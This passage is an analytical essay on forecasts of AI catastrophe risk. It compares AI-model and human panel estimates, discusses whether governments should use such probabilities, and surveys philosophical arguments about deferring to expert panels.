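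The table compares the models' forecasts dated 10 September, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, with the medians from LEAP's May and June survey. Both sets of forecasts use almost the same threshold for a catastrophe.

| Outcome | AI models | LEAP experts | LEAP superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% | 0.88% |
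| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | – |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% | – |

The economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* on 23 September, gave slightly different figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe: less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is lower than the 6% at launch, possibly because the models had since made new forecasts.

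The models' estimate for 2100 is about five times the superforecasters' and almost the same as the 12% that AI specialists gave in the XPT. If AI systems are now as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, anyone who defers to superforecasters because of their accuracy has the same reason to accept a much higher estimate. That reason is weaker for these four models, though, because the best results have mostly come from systems built specially for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten puts general models about six months behind those systems.

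The models are also not an independent panel. Like the models Kauk questioned, they may repeat published estimates, which they can also look up when answering. All four come from two companies, so they may share mistakes, and nobody knows how their training affects their answers about the dangers of AI. However, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so they do not simply repeat one figure. Because the median was 6%, three of the four estimates must have been about 4.5% or higher.

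The AI models' forecasts cover more dates than the human ones, so they show the timing of the risk more clearly. The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. This implies an average risk of about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months, which is 14 times the first year's risk. The implied average is then roughly 0.28% a year until 2050 and half that for the rest of the century, so the forecast risk is highest in the 2030s and 2040s.

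Their forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves. The institute asked each model to assume that an index of AI capabilities would be high six months later, at a score the model gave a 25% chance of being exceeded. The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. An AI model can answer hundreds of such variations, which would tire a human panel.

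### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

In November 2026, after speaking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten listed several kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet been shown to do well. One is the conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on these, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers thought AI systems had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. The increase by a factor of 1.42 comes from a conditional question, so it deserves more caution than the 0.47%.

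Questions about AI itself are another weak point, for people too. Superforecasters and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

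One explanation is that AI's various abilities improve together, so many misses may reflect a single error. If so, superforecasters could do well on AI again once progress becomes less surprising. The other explanation is that their usual method, starting from past rates and adjusting a little, doesn't suit AI. If so, the AI forecasters may have the same problem, because they rely heavily on that method. Instructing the AI forecasters to assume fast progress doesn't fix it. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the models then raise every AI forecast without working out what the assumption implies.

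AI forecasters might eventually make long-range skill easier to test. Researchers could train a model only on data from before, say, 1990, ask it about the following 30 years, and score its forecasts immediately. They would have to exclude later information from the training data, not just tell the model to ignore it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know what had happened. Even a perfect version of this test could only measure skill on the kinds of events that have already happened.

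Harford sees some promise in the smaller disasters that the dashboard also covers, since we can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Results at that level would show whether the models' forecasts of accidents and attacks are accurate. But superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about how often such harm would grow into a disaster that kills hundreds of millions, and we would learn little about that from a record of smaller incidents.

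### How researchers use the panels' figures

Some researchers need an estimate now and can't wait for better evidence. In a study of the returns to science, Clancy examines whether speeding up science would do more good than harm. Faster science improves health and incomes, but it could also help someone create an engineered pandemic. Clancy treats the XPT's forecasts as the best available estimates of that danger.

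If he leaves out the small chance that new scientific capabilities end civilisation, the benefits of faster science clearly exceed the costs. If he includes it, the conclusion depends on how much he values the distant future and on whether he uses the superforecasters' estimates or the specialists'.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both choices matter. Suppose that faster science would give people now alive an extra 100 million years of healthy life in total, and that extinction would deprive them of 320 billion years, 40 for each of eight billion people. Faster science is worthwhile if it raises the risk of extinction by less than about 0.03 percentage points (100 million divided by 320 billion). If future generations count as well, the loss is larger and the acceptable risk is smaller. Panel A thinks faster science would raise the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, and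 Panel B thinks 0.005.

| Value of everything lost in an extinction | Largest acceptable increase in risk | Panel A (0.0001%) | Panel B (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 0.03% | Speed up | Speed up |
| 100 times as much | 0.0003% | Speed up | Don't |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.00003% | Don't | Don't |

The choice of panel largely determines the conclusion only for the views in the middle row, which fall between caring only about people now alive and caring enormously about the distant future. At either extreme, the conclusion is the same whichever panel's median a researcher uses.

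Growiec and Prettner use a panel's figure more cautiously. In their economic model of advanced AI, they include the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction as one scenario, to show what would follow if the figure were right. A reader who prefers the specialists' 3% can redo the calculation with that number. With eight billion people alive, 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths and 3% to 240 million. If a policy is worthwhile even at the lower figure, policymakers can adopt it without settling which panel is right.

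### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026) that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to private companies using the results, but they say governments have to justify their actions to people who may lose by them. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, disadvantages everyone who would have used them. If it cites a probability to justify the restriction, it needs to explain where the number came from in a way that a reasonable sceptic could accept.

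Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer can when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what the forecasters most need to know.

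The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroids, because their movements and impacts are purely physical, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which is what the panels' estimates are. A panel can average out its members' random errors, but it can't supply the missing cases or theory. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a precise-looking figure hides this lack of evidence, because people are used to probabilities that come from a sound method.

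In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, a book on prediction, contrasts the XPT's estimates with a 2023 forecast by nine people who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. She suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but concludes that the predictions are so scattered "because we are clueless".

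Some of that scatter arises because the two forecasts cover different outcomes and end a century apart. But forecasters who answered identical questions have also disagreed widely, so Véliz's point still holds. She can consistently call everyone clueless and favour one group, just as someone with no idea how many stars are in the galaxy can doubt a guess of 50. It would be unjustified to treat that group's forecast as accurate just because it is less implausible, and she doesn't do so.

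Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that judgements of this kind enter policy debates with minimal quality control, whether or not anyone writes them down. In their view, governments still rely on probabilities when nobody publishes them, and refusing to publish them only makes them harder to examine.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by a tenth. The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the government values each life at $1 million, so the loss would be $800 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above:

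$20 billion / (0.1 × $800 trillion) = 0.025%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no official mentions a probability. LEAP's superforecasters said 2.4% and its experts 5%, so the government's implied estimate would be lower than both by a factor of about 100 or more, and the public could reasonably ask it to explain the difference.

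The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the answer depends heavily on the assumption that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth. If it reduced the risk by only a thousandth, the threshold would be a hundred times higher, at 2.5%. The superforecasters' estimate would then count narrowly against the rule, while the experts' would still count for it. Neither panel's estimate covers how well the rule would work, so the size of the reduction is a guess.

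Harford makes a similar point with a story about a computer company. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would use that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company making the wrong product. Likewise, a government that knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would still not know how one might happen or what would prevent it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the particular routes to disaster for much the same reason.

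Karger and colleagues can answer the charge that estimates are unavoidable but a poor basis for compelling anyone, because their case for panels doesn't depend on accurate forecasts as far ahead as 2100. They expect the most useful forecasters to be those who revise their views quickly over short periods, which would let governments adjust policy in small steps. Even if panels improved planning only one to five years ahead, they think the expected number of lives saved would be massive. Forecasts over that range are also much easier to justify to a sceptic, who can check how earlier ones turned out.

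## Whether epistemic modesty requires deference at all

If superforecasters were better judges of existential risk than specialists or ordinary readers, a modest reader would have good reason to move towards their estimate, but not necessarily to adopt it outright. Philosophers have argued for decades about when to defer completely, mostly using examples about weather forecasts, horse races and restaurant bills.

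### What it means to defer

Philosophers define deference with conditional probabilities. You defer to an expert about a claim H if, for every value of x:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

Here P is your own probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". In Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the expert is a weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, so is Elga's. You could also defer by adopting an expert's probabilities for everything at once. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* proves that this is equivalent to matching the expert claim by claim, except in one contrived kind of case.

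The definition is demanding because it must hold for every value of x. Elga would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances. Likewise, someone who adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, but would ignore them if they said 30%, is agreeing with them for her own reasons rather than deferring to them.

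A reader can instead count the panel's estimate as evidence. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and then hears that a panel puts it at 1%. She thinks a panel would give such a low figure 80% of the time if no catastrophe were coming, and 40% of the time if one were. Her new estimate should be:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 5.3%

She has taken the panel seriously enough to cut her estimate almost in half, but it is still five times the panel's.

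### Knowing more and judging better

An expert may deserve deference because she has more information than you or because she judges evidence better. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind of expert a database expert and the second an analyst expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004).

The difference matters when you know something the expert doesn't. In Elga's example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, but you can still rely on her judgement by asking what she would say if she knew. If E stands for her probabilities and X for your extra information, the formula becomes:

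P(H | the expert's probabilities are E) = E(H | X)

If the forecaster has all the measurements but is drunk, you would do better to get the measurements from her and interpret them yourself.

Superforecasters are mainly supposed to have better judgement, while specialists may also have information that other people lack. A reader in 2026 knows a good deal that the 2022 panel did not, so deferring to the panel's judgement means working out what its members would have said with the same information. Their follow-up survey partly answers this, because they also gave estimates on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. If later news has convinced a reader that it will, the superforecasters' 1% estimate under that assumption is a better guide to their judgement than their lower unconditional estimate.

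However, nobody has asked the panel about most of what has happened since it gave its estimates. A reader who wants to defer to it has to guess how its members would have reacted, and the more that has happened, the more she relies on her own reasoning instead of theirs.

### Deferring to someone who doubts herself

The formula fails when experts are unsure of their own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts "modest" in *Deference Done Better*, but the word has a different meaning in the conjecture.

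Suppose you want to defer to whichever of two forecasters, Ana and Ben, is the better judge, but you don't know which one is. Ana is 70% confident that she is the better judge, and Ben is 40% confident that Ana is. You then learn that the better judge is 70% confident that Ana is better. Only Ana gives that figure, so you can be certain that she is the better judge. Yet under the formula, you should be only 70% confident.

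One repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose Ana and Ben are each 80% confident that the other is the better judge. The better judge is then wrong about which of them is better, and if you let that person bet on it for you, you will certainly lose. You could still satisfy the repaired rule, because either of them would give the right answer after learning that they were the better judge.

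Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather use their probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a looser version of the formula: if you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain value, yours should be at least that value too. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

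Expecting an expert to get a better Brier score than one's own isn't enough reason to adopt the expert's forecast. Suppose a reader gives an event a 40% chance. She thinks an expert is equally likely to say 90% or 40%, and that the event happens 80% of the time when the expert says 90% and never when the expert says 40%. She expects the expert's Brier score to average 0.165, compared with 0.24 for her own forecast (lower is better). But if the expert says 90%, she should say 80%.

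Superforecasters earned their title through Brier scores, which barely distinguish 0.3% from 3%. You might expect them to score better than you and still have good reason to correct their smallest probabilities. Dorst and colleagues note that most deference in real life is limited to certain questions. You might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. For existential risk, the test of full deference is whether you would let superforecasters make every decision that depends on the chance of extinction.

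### Disagreement between equals

*Epistemic modesty* (2017) begins with the simplest case for modesty, in which you disagree with someone who is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and shares your basic assumptions. It is hard to see why you should favour your own view.

*What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) discusses an example that the philosopher David Christensen gave in 2007. Five friends split a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each share is $43, while a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer and take hers about as seriously as your own.

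Elga defends what he calls the equal weight view. He counts someone as your peer on a question if, before either of you considers it, you think you would be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement about it. Suppose you and a peer disagree about which horse won a race you both watched. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you could also be 70% confident after each of 100 such disagreements. You would then expect to have been right about 70 times and your peer only 30, and would conclude that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that you should have been only 50% confident each time.

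Giving someone's opinion equal weight doesn't always mean meeting in the middle. If you calculate a restaurant bill as $28 and your friend gets $280, you can reasonably think she made the mistake, because you would have said beforehand that an answer that absurd was probably wrong. By the same reasoning, if you expected someone with better judgment to be right in 80% of your disagreements, you should think there is an 80% chance that she is right when you disagree. Jehle and Fitelson found that several obvious ways of turning "equal weight" into a precise rule are untenable, so even people who accept the view may not agree on a figure.

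A common objection to Elga's equal weight view is that it would leave people with no convictions on any controversial subject. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself on abortion. Elga's view therefore doesn't require Ann to treat Beth as a peer.

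This reply also makes it easier to avoid deferring about existential risk. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about economic growth and regulation as well as extinction. Either group could cite what it sees as the other's mistakes on those subjects as a reason not to treat the other group as peers. A newcomer with no settled views on the related questions has no such reason, so Elga's argument gives her a stronger reason to defer than it gives the people who have studied the subject most.

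### One view among many

Lewis (2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*) argues that in most cases people should pay almost no attention to the view they find most persuasive and should follow an idealised consensus of experts instead.

In one argument, Lewis compares people's judgements to readings from instruments. If your thermometer reads 25 degrees and 19 equally good ones average 20, your best estimate is the average of all 20 readings, which is 20.25. Your own reading gets no extra weight, because owning a thermometer doesn't make it more accurate. Lewis also warns against counting the same reasons twice. If experts have already considered an argument, their opinion reflects it, and someone who adjusts their figure because she finds the argument persuasive gives it too much weight.

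Elga concludes that if you have 99 peers on a question, and each has considered it independently, your own assessment should count for only a hundredth of the total. Independence matters here. Suppose 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 60% of the time if they all rely on the same argument.

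Lewis's argument doesn't single out superforecasters. A consensus of experts would include specialists, and an idealised consensus isn't the same as a survey median. Deciding who the experts are and how far their actual opinions fall short of the ideal requires some of the independent judgement that Lewis wants people to rely on less.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and revise them exactly as probability theory requires, they cannot end up with different probabilities for an event when those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

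A game shows how the disagreement disappears. A host draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 9, and Ann and Bob estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. The host privately tells Ann whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. He privately tells Bob whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or is 9. Both players know both sets of groups. The ticket is a 1.

1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one in three.
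2. Bob knows that it is between 1 and 4, so he says one in two.
3. Ann says one in three again.
4. Bob realises that the ticket can't be a 4. If it were, Ann would have started with 4, 5 and 6, and his answer would have ruled out 5 and 6, making her certain. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, so he now says one in three too.

They reach agreement without telling each other what the host said. But people can agree without having pooled all their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, and two people each see a different one and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50% and have no reason to change their minds, although they could settle the question by describing what they saw.

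Persistent disagreement, like that in the 2022 tournament, shows that at least one of Aumann's assumptions is false, but not which one. The participants may have reasoned badly, or doubted one another's reasoning or honesty. They may also have started with different priors, which may not be a fault. For example, they may have disagreed from the start about how often a new technology transforms society.

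A modest person can still ask why anyone should trust a prior that came from their own temperament or upbringing. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that people can't rationally keep different priors unless they also disagree about how those priors came about. His argument applies equally to specialists and superforecasters, and neither it nor Aumann's theorem implies that specialists should move towards superforecasters rather than the reverse.

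### Whether good reasoning still counts

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that when two people disagree about the same evidence, what each should believe typically depends on who has judged it correctly. If the evidence supports your conclusion and your peer has misread it, you can keep your view and she should change hers.

Kelly (2010) discusses the horse race as a case in which both judges should suspend judgement, as the equal weight view implies. But he argues that in general people should consider both their peers' opinions and their original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they will settle on 80%. Kelly objects that a fair compromise doesn't by itself make 80% reasonable, since nothing in the evidence supports it.

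Defenders of equal weight can reply that compromising corrects only for the disagreement, so two peers who were unreasonable before they met are still unreasonable afterwards. Elga adds that comparing answers gives even the better judge no evidence that she is better. The advice to keep your view if it is correct doesn't help two people who each think they are correct.

Kelly's objection is strongest when someone can point to a definite mistake. Even a very modest reader should correct a panel's arithmetic error, whatever the panel's record. But if she only finds the panel's arguments unconvincing, its members could say the same about hers, and she needs some other reason to think that she, rather than the panel, has judged the evidence correctly.

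### Yudkowsky's attack on modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, attacked what he calls modest epistemology in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, a commenter noted that Yudkowsky's target is broader than Lewis's position.

Yudkowsky argues that how far to trust expert opinion depends on whether anyone gains by correcting it. Short-term share prices are hard to beat because anyone who finds an error can profit from it. But the governors of a central bank may lose nothing personally if their policy is bad. He had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, and he sees the growth that followed a 2013 policy change as vindication. He also describes treating his partner's winter depression with far more light bulbs than in any study he could find, which apparently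 worked.

Yudkowsky also makes a more general objection, that incompetent people's misplaced confidence is no reason for competent people to abandon theirs. He compares this to dreaming. A dreaming person may be unable to tell that he is dreaming, but that doesn't mean someone who is awake should doubt that he is awake.

A defender of modesty can reply that two successes Yudkowsky chose himself don't show how often people are right when they think they have outdone the experts. In the Japanese case he agreed with some economists, which a modest person could also have done. The comparison with dreaming is less helpful when two people are both awake and each thinks the other is confused. Yudkowsky agrees that people should test their judgement with bets and experiments, but nobody can test their judgement about extinction by 2100 this way.

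His argument about incentives does give the reader a reason to trust the panels less. Nobody will profit from having been right about human extinction, and on long-range questions the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. But the reader's incentives are also weak, so the argument doesn't show that her own estimate is any better.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

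In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement on a question should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If someone is better than you at finding the truth, she reasons, you do worse by letting your own reasons override their judgement.

Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly, with unrelated errors. Only she is right on 27% of questions, and only you are right on 7%. When you disagree, she is right about 79% of the time (0.27 divided by 0.34). If you can't tell in which disagreements she is wrong, you should follow her every time.

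Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that if an authority's word replaces everything you know about a subject, you can't tell when the authority is badly wrong. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say along with our other evidence. Defenders of replacement can answer that you keep your reasons for trusting the authority and can withdraw that trust. But you may need some knowledge of the subject to know when to withdraw it. For example, if a forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, you need to know something about weather to recognise that the forecast is absurd.

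Replacing your judgement with the authority's can discard useful evidence. By the same arithmetic, when the two of you agree, you are both right about 95% of the time (0.63 divided by 0.66). Her agreement with you should therefore make you more than 90% confident, but you would stay at 90% if her judgement replaced yours. This holds only if your errors are unrelated. If she has already considered all your reasons, adding them to hers would count them twice.

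Gallow's formal account shows what replacement assumes. He calls a piece of evidence "admissible" if you should go on deferring to an expert after you learn it. Replacement treats your own reasons as admissible:

P(H | the expert says x, and your own reasons) = x

Epistemic modesty plausibly requires deference from someone whose only reasons are the standard arguments about AI. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had studied those arguments for weeks and could mostly restate them. It is much less plausible that modesty requires deference from someone who has a new argument or knows about later events.

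Whether to defer also depends on why an authority deserves trust. Goldman discusses the philosopher Richard Foley's distinction between fundamental authority, which people have even if we know nothing special about their reliability, and derivative authority, which depends on reasons to think they are well placed to know. The superforecasters' special authority is derivative. The reasons for trusting them come largely from their performance on short-range questions, and those reasons weaken as the questions become less similar.

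### Modesty about modesty

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers disagree about it, so people who hold it seem to have reason to be less confident in it. Strong modesty like Lewis's faces a worse problem, because most philosophers reject it. A reader who deferred to them on this question would have to stop deferring so readily on others. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Lewis's essay, observes that this is a paradox only if the philosophers really are experts.

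A modest person could deny that philosophers are experts on how to form beliefs, since no one has measured whether their advice makes other people's beliefs more accurate. But she would then be trusting her own view of what makes someone an expert over the views of many people who have studied the question.

Elga argued in 2010 that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, because if it recommended a rival rule, anyone following it would have contradictory instructions. Critics find the exemption convenient, since every other disputed opinion has to give way to disagreement. Another reply is that a principle can be true even if it gives people a reason to doubt it. If a stranger tells you never to take advice from strangers, you can't consistently take his word for it, but the advice may still be good.

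The problem makes full deference harder to justify, though it doesn't refute modesty. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 10% and a panel's is 1%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she ought to adopt the panel's figure and a 70% chance that she can keep her own. If she weights the two estimates by those chances, she gets 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.3%. Philosophers dispute whether averaging is the right response to such doubts, but it is hard to see why someone who has them should simply adopt the panel's 1%.

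### What to believe, say and work on

Someone who defers to others about what to believe may still have reason to report her own view. A reader commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty* on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished a person's private view from the belief they reach after considering their peers' opinions. Someone might find the arguments for a 10% risk convincing but believe the risk is 2% because better judges disagree. She should use the 2% when she makes decisions, but if she joins a panel, the 10% may be more useful to the other members.

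Suppose one person studies a risk and says 1%. Nine others would have said 5% after looking into it, but they defer to her and report 1% too. The panel appears unanimous, although only one person has formed an opinion. If all ten had studied the risk and reported their own estimates, the median would have been 5%. A reader who intends to defer to the panel therefore has reason to want its members to form their own views.

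Elga mentions a related free-rider problem that Christian List and Philip Pettit described. Each person can save effort by adopting the group's opinion, but if everyone does so, nobody examines the evidence. *Tools for deferring gracefully* sensibly recommends choosing which questions to work through yourself, deferring on most others, and saying openly when you defer.

People can also have good reasons to keep working on arguments they think are probably wrong. A specialist might lower her estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.38% and still spend her career on the problem, because so many lives are at stake. Her work could uncover a mistake the panel missed. If every specialist gave up an argument as soon as a panel rejected it, later panels would have less evidence to judge.

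### From modesty to full deference

Modesty only prevents a reader from favouring her own estimate because it is hers. Before it can require her to adopt a panel's estimate, she has to accept four further premises:

1. **Reliability:** the panel is more likely than she is to be right about this question, and she can judge this without relying on the reasoning in dispute.
2. **Information:** the panel considered everything relevant that she knows, or she can work out what it would have said if it had.
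3. **Replacement:** once she knows the panel's estimate, her own reasons give her no cause to adjust it.
4. **No equal rival:** no other group that gives a different estimate has an equally good claim to her trust.

If a panel is only as reliable as a reader, modesty supports a compromise between their estimates. If the panel is more reliable but the reader has independent reasons for her view, she should move most of the way to the panel's figure, but not necessarily all the way. *How to serve two epistemic masters* discusses Gallow's proof that you can't fully defer to each of two experts and also plan to average their figures when they differ, if you think they might disagree. A reader who trusts both superforecasters and specialists therefore can't treat a simple average as full deference to both.

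Replacement is the hardest premise to defend for existential risk, because arguments and later events can give a reader reasons that a panel never considered. If she accepts all four premises, she must follow the panel whether its estimate rises or falls. A sceptic who defers to superforecasters at 0.38% would have to raise her own estimate to 10% if they raised theirs to 10%.

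## Which panel to defer to, and how much weight to give it

A reader who accepts modesty shouldn't favour her own estimate, but she still has to decide whose to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI specialists put it at 3%, so she can't adopt both. Even Lewis, who half-jokingly calls himself a "modesty radical" in *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, thinks people must first weigh up different classes of expert and work out which are more relevant.

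*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between experts who contradict each other. A reader can try to settle the question herself or judge how reliable the experts are. The paper describes the first as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a significant edge over her. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second and lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

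### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. Most readers can't judge whether training is likely to give an AI system goals its developers never intended. They can better judge whether governments tend to deal with dangers in time, because earlier dangers left a public record. Superforecasters and specialists disagreed largely about how well people would control AI, so a reader depends on them less than in a purely technical dispute. But informed people also interpret the record differently. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people who worry about AI may also be the ones who think the Cold War came close to nuclear catastrophe.

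A novice can also learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent can answer none of hers, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, since a good debater can have both without knowing the subject. Neither side dominated the debates about AI in this way. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each group could explain most of the other's case but was not persuaded by it.

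A credential shows that established experts think someone has mastered their field's methods and basic facts, so it is only as good as those methods. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that the scientific evidence for their expertise was very doubtful. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how AI systems work, but earning one doesn't test their ability to predict whether such systems will end humanity. Superforecasters are unusual because they earn their title by making accurate forecasts, although only on short-range questions.

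A reader who has verified some experts' skill could ask them to appraise the others. That doesn't help much here, because each group mostly trusts its own members. In the 2023 study, each group expected to revise its estimates most if people like its own members changed their minds, and less if people on the other side did.

Superforecasters do modestly better on the test of interests and biases. Goldman describes a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some AI safety researchers might likewise lose funding and standing if people stopped worrying about AI, whereas a superforecaster can put the risk at 0.38% or 30% without endangering their career. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's, because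 the colleagues who might have exposed it have it too.

However, specialists' interests don't all point the same way. People who work for AI companies may gain if the public thinks their products are safe. Nuclear specialists also had reasons to exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, but in Tetlock's 25-year study they overestimated it slightly less than generalists did. Superforecasters have a reputation for sobriety to protect, which could make some of them reluctant to give a figure that sounds alarmist.

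Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can't say whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it does. If someone repeatedly predicts such things correctly, a novice can infer that she has some special knowledge or method without understanding it.

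A correct prediction is stronger evidence of skill when there were many ways to be wrong, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works from tens of thousands. Predicting that humanity will survive the year is weak evidence, since almost everyone gets it right. On the 2022 tournament's harder questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, with specialists ahead on AI and behind on climate technology. A reader who cares only about AI could give the specialists more weight for this, but the AI questions were about how capable AI would become, not whether it would kill people.

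### Why 89 superforecasters are not 89 independent opinions

Goldman warns against choosing between groups of experts by counting their members, which here would favor the specialists. More than 1,300 researchers answered the main question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with a median of 5%, while only 89 superforecasters took part in the tournament. But if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

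His argument uses likelihood ratios, which compare how probable some evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. Suppose an expert called Xavier would warn that an AI system is dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. His warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A second expert, Yasmin, then agrees with him. What her agreement adds depends on how she reached it:

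- If she repeats his warnings 90% of the time whether he is right or wrong, the combined factor is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9), which is still 4.
- If she checks his reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when he is right but only 45% of the time when he is wrong, the combined factor is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.45), or 8.

If Yasmin is as likely to repeat Xavier's false warnings as his true ones, her agreement adds no evidence that a warning is true, even if she repeats only 40% of his warnings.

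The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume experts to be independent unless she had evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. Many of the tournament's specialists had links to effective altruism, where Toby Ord's book was influential. The superforecasters had no comparable authority on AI, but they had earned their title in contests that rewarded similar habits. Both groups then spent months reading their teammates' arguments.

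A standard formula shows how much such similarity matters. Suppose the members of a panel make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of r. The average of n members' estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between members' errors | 30 people | 89 people | 1,321 people |
|---|---|---|---|
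| 0 | 30 | 89 | 1,321 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
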